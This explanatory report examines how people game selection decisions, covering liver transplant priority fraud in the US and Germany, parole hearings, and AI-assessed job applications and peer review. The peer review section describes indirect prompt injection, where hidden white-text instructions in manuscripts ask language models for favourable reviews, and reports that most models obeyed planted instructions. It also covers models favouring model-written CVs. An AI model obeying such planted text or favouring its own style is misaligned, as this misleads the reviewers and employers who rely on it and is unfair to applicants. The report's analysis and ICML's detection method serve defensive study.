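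UK Finance says better security has pushed criminals towards manipulating people. This is plausible, but national totals cannot show whether the same criminals switched methods. UK Finance also has an interest in this account, because its members pay the refunds and it wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost. Some of the investment scams that victims reported in 2025 and 2026 will have started earlier. Firms told Open Banking (2026), an industry body, however, that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but had not fundamentally changed.

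The two categories also do not separate attacks on machines from attacks on people. Many online card payments now require a one-time passcode sent by the bank to the cardholder. Criminals often get it by deceiving her, and UK Finance still counts the payment as unauthorised because she did not make it. UK Finance does not say how much of the £423.5 million lost to fraudulent remote card purchases in 2025 involved such deception. It credits the passcodes and similar checks with reducing the average loss per case, which fell from about £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, although the number of cases more than doubled over the same period.

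## Liver waiting lists and parole hearings

Unlike the payment fraudsters in the previous section, the doctors who gamed liver waiting lists were insiders. They wanted livers for their own patients and also supplied the facts used to rank patients. At a parole hearing, much of the information comes from the prisoner, and the board has to decide how much of it to believe.

### Intensive care as a way up the list

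More than 2,000 Americans a year died waiting for a liver in the period that Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) covers. Transplant centres in a deceased donor's local area had first claim on a usable liver, and the system was meant to give it to the sickest patient.

Until March 2002, a patient in intensive care ranked ahead of every local patient waiting for a liver who wasn't, however sick the others were. Within each group, the order depended on broad bands of clinical scores and then on time spent waiting. Doctors controlled several of these factors, most importantly who went into intensive care. They could also put patients on the list years before they needed a liver, or exaggerate the build-up of fluid in the abdomen, which is hard to measure without surgery.

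The best-known case involved the University of Illinois, one of several centres competing for livers in Chicago. According to newspaper reports that Snyder quotes, some of its intensive-care patients spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard a liver was available. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, eventually fined the university $2 million.

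The ranking followed a rule rather than a human judge's choice of recipients, but the rule relied on a fact that doctors could change at their discretion.

On 1 March 2002 the US replaced it with the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, a score that uses three blood tests to predict the risk of dying within three months. In its original form,

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

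Here ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver removes from the blood, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 has a score of about 15. The score does not depend on whether she is in intensive care or how long she has waited.

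### What happened when intensive care stopped counting

Snyder compared the 5,221 liver transplants in the year before the change with the 5,368 in the year after it. He also compared the 23 local areas that had only one transplant centre with the 27 that had several. A centre with no local rivals gained little by moving a patient up the list, because most of the people that patient overtook were also its own patients. A centre with local rivals could get a liver that would otherwise have gone to one of them.

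| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who came from intensive care | 24.4% | 13.4% |
| The same, in areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| The same, in areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD of intensive-care recipients, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD of intensive-care recipients, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

The use of intensive care fell by almost half, even though the average recipient was slightly sicker than before. Each additional centre in an area was associated with a further fall of about 3.6 percentage points. This estimate stayed between 3.3 and 4.8 points when Snyder allowed for local trends, the scarcity of livers and other differences. MELD scores also indicate that competing centres had been putting healthier people into intensive care before the change and stopped afterwards.

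The evidence for gaming is strong, because there is no obvious medical reason for doctors to suddenly need fewer intensive-care beds for sicker patients. The evidence that competition caused it is weaker. Snyder points out that he had no independent source of variation in the number of centres, so areas with several centres may have differed in other relevant ways.

Snyder found no sign that this gaming sent livers to the wrong people. If it had, the average recipient should have become noticeably sicker after the reform in areas with several centres, compared with areas with one. His estimates make it unlikely that each extra centre added more than 0.66 points to the average MELD score, which he equates with a difference of about 0.3 percent in expected one-year survival.

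He suggests that the centres cancelled out each other's gaming. Suppose two centres each put their ten sickest patients into intensive care. All 20 move ahead of everyone else, but they were probably near the top already. Neither centre can safely stop, because its patients would then fall behind the other's. Many patients therefore receive unnecessary intensive care, and the order stays much the same. However, an average can stay the same even if some patients lose their place to healthier ones. The comparison would also miss any distortion that was equally common in areas with one centre.

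The pattern is similar for heart transplants. Snyder cites Scanlon and colleagues (2004), who found that patients were more likely to be in the most urgent category where more centres competed. The association disappeared after 1999, when new rules made that category less subjective. But competition seems to have affected heart patients again later. *Rationing through Classification* cites Parker and colleagues (2018), who found more signs of over-treatment in heart patients where more centres competed. If a treatment raises a patient's priority, doctors can game the list by giving it to someone who doesn't need it, which exposes that patient to its medical risks.

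Money is not the only motive for breaking the rules. Burbano and Ostler (2018), in *Differences in Misconduct by Nonprofit, Public, and For-profit Organizations*, used the same reform to compare types of transplant centre. They predicted that for-profit centres would be the most likely to break rules for financial gain and non-profit centres the most likely to do so to help their patients, and they report that the evidence fits. A doctor's loyalty to her own patients is normally a virtue, but it makes her unreliable when she reports unverified facts that help decide who gets a transplant first.

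### Exceptions, and the board that judges them

MELD leaves out some dangers. A patient with liver cancer may have fairly good blood tests while the tumour grows too large for a transplant to help. A centre can therefore ask for an exception, which gives the patient a higher score than the blood tests do. Exceptions bring back human judgement, but they also give centres a new reason to exaggerate a patient's risk.

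At first, regional boards decided on these requests. In *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates*, Gish, Wong and colleagues reviewed 6,533 applications from 2005 to 2008 and found that denial rates varied considerably between boards. They argued for a single national board. The National Liver Review Board took over in 2019, and its reviewers work from written guidance. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that sets the rules, describes this guidance in *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS* as covering diagnoses and situations that official policy does not.

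Not every request reaches a reviewer. According to UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), nine diagnoses qualify for automatic approval if the patient meets set criteria. Schumacher (2025), in *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report*, counted the first requests that centres made for their patients between June 2022 and June 2024:

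| Who decided | Requests | Approved | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, automatically | 3,058 | 100% | – |
| Reviewers for adult liver cancer | 4,431 | 82.7% | 14.5% |
| Reviewers for other adult diagnoses | 1,490 | 52.1% | 44.1% |
| Reviewers for children | 1,084 | 67.0% | 30.2% |

Centres withdrew most of the remaining requests. They must renew each exception every 90 days. The computer approved 84 percent of the renewals, and the overall approval rate was 96.5 percent.

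In 2024, 14.1 percent of adult liver recipients still had an exception for liver cancer and another 5.6 percent had one for a different reason, according to Kwong, Lake and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. The other 80.3 percent received a liver based on their blood tests, a larger share than ten years earlier. The current version of the score, MELD 3.0, also takes account of sodium, albumin and the patient's sex.

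None of these sources measured gaming. A high approval rate could mean that reviewers are too trusting, or that centres mostly ask when they have a good case. The reviewers do seem to look at the medical facts. In the study UPMC describes, of 4,179 liver-cancer requests that went to reviewers, the patients they turned down had larger tumours on average and almost three times the level of a protein associated with the cancer. These patients are less suitable for a transplant from a dead donor, so the denials made medical sense. But the study used the facts centres submitted, so it could not show whether reviewers would notice a false one.

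Death rates provide a rough check on whether exceptions go to people who need them. Schumacher found that patients with exceptions for reasons other than liver cancer received transplants faster than patients without exceptions, at rates of 178 and 132 per 100 years of active waiting. Kwong and colleagues report that, among adults in 2024, patients with these exceptions also had a higher death rate before transplant than other candidates. Few of them would be expected to die on the list if centres were inventing urgency on a large scale, so widespread exaggeration looks unlikely for this group, though individual centres could still be doing it.

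The method for setting exception scores also limits what a centre can gain. Most requests are for three points less than the median score of recent transplant recipients in the area, so a persuasive doctor usually cannot choose the number to argue for. Since June 2022, the area has been the one around the donor's hospital instead of the patient's, so nobody knows the patient's exact score until a liver becomes available. OPTN made this change so that similar patients at neighbouring centres would have similar scores. The change may also make it harder to aim for a particular place on the list, but nobody has tested this.

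### The German doctors who falsified the data

Germany adopted MELD in 2006. In 2012 German newspapers reported that doctors had been gaming the score by falsifying the data used to calculate it, which they could do without exceptions.

One method used a special rule for patients on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood because the kidneys have failed. Dialysis lowers creatinine, so a very ill patient could look healthier than she is. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics* explains that the formula corrects for this by using a creatinine of 4 for anyone who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week. The patient in the earlier example had a creatinine of 1 and a score of 15. If her doctor falsely reports two sessions of dialysis, her score rises by 9.57 × ln(4), or about 13 points, to 28, without anyone tampering with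 a blood sample.

The first revelations led an independent commission to examine the transplants done at all 24 German liver programmes in 2010 and 2011. During this review, the university clinic in Leipzig admitted that it had wrongly registered 38 people as dialysis patients between 2010 and 2012. Medical Xpress' *Transplant scandal prompts German reforms* (2013) reports that the clinic could not rule out bribery. According to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, the commission reported serious violations at four programmes, in Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Münster, in September 2013. The violations included false laboratory results and false dialysis records, and the commission saw signs that staff had falsified them systematically and deliberately.

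Only some centres cheated, as Zeier (2021) also notes in *The Silence of Organizations*, so the harm may have been worse than in the American areas that Snyder studied. False claims can cancel out when every centre exaggerates, but when only four of 24 do, patients at the honest centres lose their places. Nobody seems to have measured how many died as a result. The scandal may also have reduced the supply of organs for everyone. According to a 2013 report in the BMJ, officials at the German foundation that coordinates donation blamed the scandal for much of a fall in donations, though critics also blamed the foundation.

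The broadcaster DW reported allegations that a doctor in Regensburg falsified data for more than 20 patients between 2004 and 2006, when Germany mostly still used its older, more clinical system. He then moved to Göttingen, where he allegedly did the same for about 20 more under MELD. A court acquitted him in 2015. If the allegations about the data are right, the falsification began before the fixed score and continued under it, though the new system changed which facts were worth falsifying.

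A review board would not have helped much either, because its members would have read the same false dialysis record. The American reform succeeded against one kind of gaming by replacing a factor doctors could control with blood tests that were harder to fake. The German doctors exploited dialysis, an input that still depended on their word. The obvious fix is to check that input against records the transplant team does not control, such as the dialysis unit's own log or bills. Colombia's poverty score and the European bank's loan ratings needed the same kind of check.

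### Prisoners who made a good impression

A parole board decides whether a prisoner may leave prison before his sentence ends, usually under supervision. The board may have a risk score, but it often also hears the prisoner speak, which gives him a chance to influence the decision directly.

For *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009) reviewed the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prisons. Ninety of the men met the criteria for psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include superficial charm, habitual lying and a lack of remorse. The researchers expected these men to succeed more often than the others when they applied for release, despite their records, because they would perform well at their hearings.

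The men with psychopathy were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to be granted release, and they did worse once they were out. A board that judged both groups equally well would have released a higher proportion of the psychopathic men only if a higher proportion of them were safe to release. Their later failures suggest that the board underestimated their risk.

The study did not observe gaming. Porter and colleagues worked from files, so they could not show that these men misled anyone at a hearing or that board members would have decided differently without a hearing. Psychopathic prisoners might also have applied more persistently or prepared better paperwork. The men were in prison in the 1990s, and a board that receives a psychopathy score today may treat it as a reason to refuse release. The study also did not compare the board's decisions with those of a formula. It is best read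 as a warning that the people most skilled at making a good impression may be among the most dangerous, not as an estimate of how often boards are fooled.

### Why hearings are easy to game

Research on lie detection makes the researchers' explanation plausible. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special equipment or training, whether someone was lying. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognised 47 percent of the lies and 61 percent of the true statements.

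Suppose a board with this ability hears 100 prisoners who say they have changed, and 30 of them are lying. It would disbelieve 14 of the liars and 27 of the 70 honest prisoners. Two thirds of the prisoners it disbelieved would be honest, and it would believe 16 liars. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed, which puts honest prisoners at a disadvantage in a hearing. Liars benefit because people tend to think that someone they are talking to is honest.

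A real board has the prisoner's file, can ask about contradictions, and may have known him for years, advantages that these judges usually lacked. Many of the lies in the experiments also had little at stake. The figures suggest that a prisoner's manner is poor evidence when board members have nothing to check it against, but because of these differences they can't be used to estimate how accurate parole boards are.

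An interview can make a decision worse when the person deciding already has good information. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked students to predict other students' grades from background facts, including earlier grades. For some predictions, the students also interviewed the person whose grades they were predicting. These predictions were less accurate than those made without an interview, because irrelevant impressions distracted the students from the earlier grades.

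Some of the interviewees were secretly answering questions at random, and the interviewers formed their impressions just as confidently as when the answers were real. In another of the experiments, people said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview at all. This matters for gaming because a judge who can be convinced by random answers is unlikely to notice that a prisoner has rehearsed his answers.

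The participants were students guessing grades from conversations with no fixed questions, so the results may not apply to trained board members who ask every prisoner the same things. But they show why people's confidence in their judgment is a bad test of whether a hearing helped. To find out whether it did, a board would have to record its predictions before and after each hearing and compare both with what the prisoners later did.

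### Facts that nobody can rewrite

Both cases suggest that the choice of facts matters as much as the choice between a person and a formula. Human discretion gave doctors and prisoners ways to influence a decision that a score built on secure facts would have denied them. But a formula with an unchecked dialysis entry was no more secure than a board listening to a rehearsed speech. The main facts in the two cases differ mostly in who can change them and how easily anyone can check:

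| Fact | Who could change it without changing the real need or risk | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Place in intensive care | The patient's doctors | Compare with blood tests |
| Blood tests | Staff who handle samples or results | Repeat the test elsewhere |
| Report of dialysis | The transplant centre | Dialysis log or bills |
| Age and past convictions | Almost nobody | Official records |
| Remorse and plans expressed in an interview | The prisoner | Few direct checks |
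| Behaviour over months of supervision | The prisoner, with more effort | Notes from several observers |

Some risk tools rely mainly on the fourth row. The Static-99, a widely used score for men convicted of sexual offences, consists mostly of age and criminal history, and a prisoner cannot change his record by what he says in an interview. Other tools add questions about attitudes, friends or drug use, and a prisoner can shade his answers if the assessor relies on an interview alone. A tool scored this way is open to some of the same gaming as the hearing, even though its numerical score makes it look objective.

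But a man who has stopped drinking and learned a trade has the same convictions as before, so he can lower a score of this kind only by growing older. Such a score would also leave out useful information. *Dynamic Predictors of Sexual Recidivism*, a Canadian government study, found that offenders' attitudes and behaviour under supervision were strongly associated with reoffending, even after allowing for fixed factors such as their records. Most of this evidence came from interviews with supervising officers, whose memories might have been influenced by later events, but the same warning signs appeared, less strongly, in notes the officers had written at the time.

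Those officers were also using human judgement, but they based it on months of watching a prisoner rather than an hour of listening to him. He can put on an act for them too, though he has to keep it up on ordinary days and in front of different people. A board unsure about a prisoner could begin with short, supervised absences from prison and ask officers to record specific behaviour, such as missed appointments or failed drug tests. It could then give those records a fixed weight alongside his age and convictions, or decide for itself how much they matter. Either way, he would have to behave well over time to improve his chances.

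## Job applications and papers judged by language models

Employers may now use a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can read and write prose, to assess job applicants. Language models are also used to read research papers, sometimes by reviewers who are supposed to read the papers themselves. These models fall somewhere between a fixed score and a human judge. They can assess a cover letter or an interview transcript that a formula could not use, but an applicant can often use the same model at home and redraft the letter until it gets a high rating.

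### How people behave when a machine is judging

People change how they present themselves to a machine even when they know nothing about its criteria. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, they posted two identical jobs for an event planner on Upwork, a site for freelancers. One advertisement told applicants that an AI would assess them, and the other that a person would. On a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), the 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average for the AI and 4.02 for the person. The difference was 0.25 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.49, and the researchers could not guarantee that the two groups were random.

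Online experiments gave firmer results, with differences in self-ratings of 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. In one, participants who expected no assessment rated their analytical thinking at 5.42 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI.

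Goergen and colleagues attribute this to a common belief that AI values analysis over intuition. Participants who were asked to write down why their expectations of the AI might be wrong described themselves much as they would have for a human assessor. The belief may well be wrong for a particular system, in which case applicants misrepresent themselves without improving their chances.

The researchers also calculated who would qualify for a job that required a self-rating above 6. About 27 percent of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment. The researchers chose that threshold as an example, and some of these people might have answered differently on another day, regardless of who assessed them. The researchers did not check who would have been good at the job.

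In the last study, some participants learned that an AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision. They presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected only an AI, but more analytical than people who expected only a human. Leaving the final decision to a person therefore reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

Other experiments have looked at plain lying. Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, ran two with 848 people in total. In the first, participants tossed a coin ten times at home and earned 2 Swiss francs for each toss they reported as a win. Nobody could check. Some reported to a person over Skype, while others typed their results into an online form or spoke to an automated system that played recorded messages. The working paper version, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), has the averages:

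| Participants reported to | Tosses reported as wins | Losing tosses reported as wins (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| A person, by voice | 54% | 8% |
| A person, in writing | 56% | 12% |
| A recorded voice | 60% | 20% |
| An online form | 62% | 23% |

The last column assumes that half the tosses were actually wins and that nobody claimed fewer wins than they had. Participants were almost three times as likely to claim eight or more wins when they reported to a machine than when they reported to a person. Cohn and colleagues think people lied less to a person because they cared what the person thought of them. In the second experiment, participants could choose between a call and the form, and those who had earlier reported suspiciously many wins tended to choose the form.

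Later work only partly supports this. The machines in the earlier experiments did not check anything, whereas one used by an employer or a tax office might. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) paid people according to the die roll they reported, but a human or a machine might check the report and penalise a lie. When participants knew how the check worked, they cheated about as much with a human as with a machine. When the process was unclear, they cheated more with the machine, and tended either to tell the truth or to claim the maximum. In another experiment, people were more honest with humans than with chatbots in some conditions, but they were as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with a person.

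A human presence may therefore deter some lies, but explaining how a machine checks the answers may do so more cheaply. Keeping the machine check vague seems to encourage bigger lies, which is a drawback of secrecy that the models of gaming leave out. These were laboratory experiments with small sums of money, so the effect on a real job application could be quite different.

Some applicants describe gaming AI interviews in accounts that *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) collected from research interviews and Reddit. Forty-one Reddit users and nine interviewees described deliberately using certain keywords. Others had a language model write their answers, and some used an AI voice to deliver them. The accounts don't show how often these tactics work.

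### Hidden instructions in research papers

Journals and conferences use peer review, in which experts advise them on whether to accept a paper. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that some researchers had hidden messages in their manuscripts asking language models for favourable reviews. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, Nikkei's reporters found 17 such papers, with the messages in white or tiny text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports 18, with messages ranging from a simple request for praise to a detailed evaluation framework.

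This trick is called indirect prompt injection. A language model receives the paper and the reviewer's request as one piece of text, so it may treat a sentence in the paper as part of the request.

Some authors said they had meant to catch reviewers who were using AI against the rules. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects this defence because the messages consistently favoured the authors. A harmless mark that showed up in the review would have been enough to catch those reviewers. The number of papers found is probably an undercount, since authors can hide a message during peer review and delete it before publication.

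ICML, a large machine learning conference, called the practice scientific misconduct. Its 2025 reviewers were not allowed to use language models to write reviews, but the organisers did not accept this as an excuse. In a statement quoted in Willison (2025), they compared the practice to bribing a reviewer who is not supposed to take bribes. Among publishers, Elsevier bans AI in peer review, while Springer Nature permits limited use if reviewers disclose it.

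This trick does not work on a human reader, who does not see white text on a white page and would treat it as evidence of cheating if she did. ICML's reviewers were all human, so the hidden messages could work only on those who gave the paper to a model and passed off the result as their own opinion. Human reviewers do not protect against the trick if they copy what a model wrote.

The following year, ICML used the same technique to find such reviewers. The organisers picked two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the paper telling any language model to include both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of picking a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both was almost certainly written by a model. A person also checked each flagged review.

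The organisers caught 506 reviewers using a language model after they had agreed not to. These reviewers had written 795 such reviews, about 1 percent of all reviews at the conference. Many were also authors, whom the conference requires to review other people's work, and ICML rejected 497 of their papers. The true number of violations was probably higher, because a reviewer could evade detection by removing the instruction or rewording the review, and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

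In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction, and included two odd phrases, more than 80 percent of the time. The tests do not show whether an author's hidden message would have raised a paper's rating, and none of these sources measured how many papers were accepted because of such messages.

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that this misled at least one reviewer. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw the text when he converted a paper to another format. He assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after finding the same kind of text in a second paper, but other reviewers may not have realised their mistake.

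### Models that prefer the writing of models

Applicants and authors may not need a hidden message to sway a language model, because models tend to favour text that a model wrote. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked several models to choose between pairs of products, research papers or films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a model. The models consistently leaned towards the model-written descriptions. A small group of human raters had a weaker preference for them.

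*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that applicants who wrote their CV with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. These applicants change only the wording, not the facts, so checking their CVs against official records would find nothing wrong.

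The simulation did not involve real employers, many of whom combine a model's rating with other information. The bias is easier to reduce than most forms of gaming. Xu and colleagues cut it by more than half with simple changes aimed at the model's ability to recognise its own style. An employer could also have a model extract the facts from each CV and score only those facts, though applicants could still lie.

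### The same technology and human readers

Human readers can be worse off too, even when they are not fooled. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a site where freelancers apply for posted jobs. Before language models were widely available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for a freelancer whose cover letter was tailored to the job. Tailoring a letter took effort, which was a sign of a better worker. Once a model could tailor a letter in seconds, employers stopped paying extra for freelancers who sent tailored letters.

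Like Frankel and Kartik's lender, these employers gave less weight to a signal that had become easy to produce. Polished letters could then mislead them less, but employers still lost the information that letters used to provide. Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of that loss by simulating a market in which letters carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Data from actual hiring on the site show that employers gave letters less weight, but these two figures depend on the model and on its assumption that letters became completely uninformative.

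Photographs can also influence human raters. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), 570 people rated applicants for a customer service job. Applicants with attractive AI-generated faces scored 0.16 points higher on hireability than applicants with real faces. Participants who had seen the AI-generated faces also rated later applicants with real faces lower, so one applicant's fake photograph could harm the next applicant. The effect on hireability was small, and an employer can avoid it by not asking for photographs.

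*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results concern persuasion in general, not selection decisions. Unlike a donor deciding whether to support a cause, a recruiter compares candidates and can ask for proof. The study suggests that an applicant who prepares his arguments with an AI could speak more convincingly, but nobody has shown that this makes hiring panels choose worse people.

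### Advice on raising a score

Language models can also help people respond to an ordinary fixed score. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised them on which features to work on, without seeing the scoring formula. The researchers compared the results with the best response that strategic classification predicts for people who do know the formula. The table shows the average rise in scores that run from 0 to 1:

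| Setting | Predicted best response | GPT-5's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.002 |

GPT-5's advice could lead to higher scores than the theory's "best" response because that response also takes effort into account. GPT-5 sometimes advised people to put in more effort than the higher score was worth.

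GPT-5 failed with loans because it gave conventional advice, such as reducing debt, using less of the available credit and earning more. The formula mostly rewarded taking on more property loans, which a sensible adviser would be unlikely to guess. Keeping a formula secret can therefore still protect it where it departs from common sense, but the features involved are probably also the least useful for predicting whether someone will repay.

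Most of the gain in hiring scores came from improvement rather than gaming. GPT-5 told applicants to concentrate on computer skills and education, which the researchers assumed would make them better qualified, and real qualifications rose by 0.308, almost as much as the score. But for public assistance, the main advice was to have a lower income. Xie and colleagues count this as a real change in eligibility, though a government is unlikely to welcome it.

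In Ghalme and colleagues' simulation, secrecy about the scoring rule did the most harm to applicants with few contacts to learn from. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that anyone can now get a reasonable first guess from a chatbot. But their study is only indirect evidence that gaming has become easier, because it did not measure the effort or expense involved, or whether real people would follow the advice. It also did not ask the models to help anyone lie. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may give better advice.

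### Live tests, interviews and new rules

Some employers have gone back to watching candidates work. In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would hold at least one round of interviews in person. A live test makes it much harder for a candidate to have a model write the answers, and a programmer who can solve a new problem in front of an interviewer probably has some real skill. But live interviews take staff time, and an interviewer who chats instead of setting a task may be swayed by charm, as parole boards may be.

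A cheaper option is to have an AI conduct the interview. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a trial by Jabarian and Henkel in which a firm randomly assigned applicants to a human or an AI interviewer, and human recruiters made the decision in both cases. The comparison covered 53,660 applications. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work, and more staying for the short period the trial covered. This is good evidence that a machine can gather useful information for a human decision-maker, though it does not show which interviewer was easier to game.

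Interviews may also require some of the effort that cover letters no longer do. *Better Together* (2025), which reports experiments with AI interviews, found that candidates who completed one were later more likely to get a new job than those who did not. This was true even of those who failed the interview, which suggests that completing it signaled motivation. But *Better Together* also cites a trial in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the number of applicants who continued by about 53 percent. Women and the most qualified applicants were the most likely to drop out. An employer that makes applying harder can therefore lose the people it most wants, perhaps because they have other offers.

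Conferences have relied more on rules and detection. ICLR, a third machine learning conference, requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models, and rejects papers that use them extensively without disclosure. NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, 18.4 percent of the total, after running a program that detects AI-written text. Audits had found that the program wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand human-written papers. Such detection can enforce a rule about who writes the text, but passing or failing it doesn't show whether a paper is correct or good.

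Having a person check an AI's decisions has mostly improved how applicants see the process. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejections. The studies did not establish that the reviewed decisions were more accurate. NeurIPS has designed an experiment that could help answer that question for peer review. It randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with a language model they can use freely, or with one that comes with structured guidance. To learn about gaming as well, the organisers could plant the same false claim in papers given to all three groups and count how many reviewers in each group notice it.
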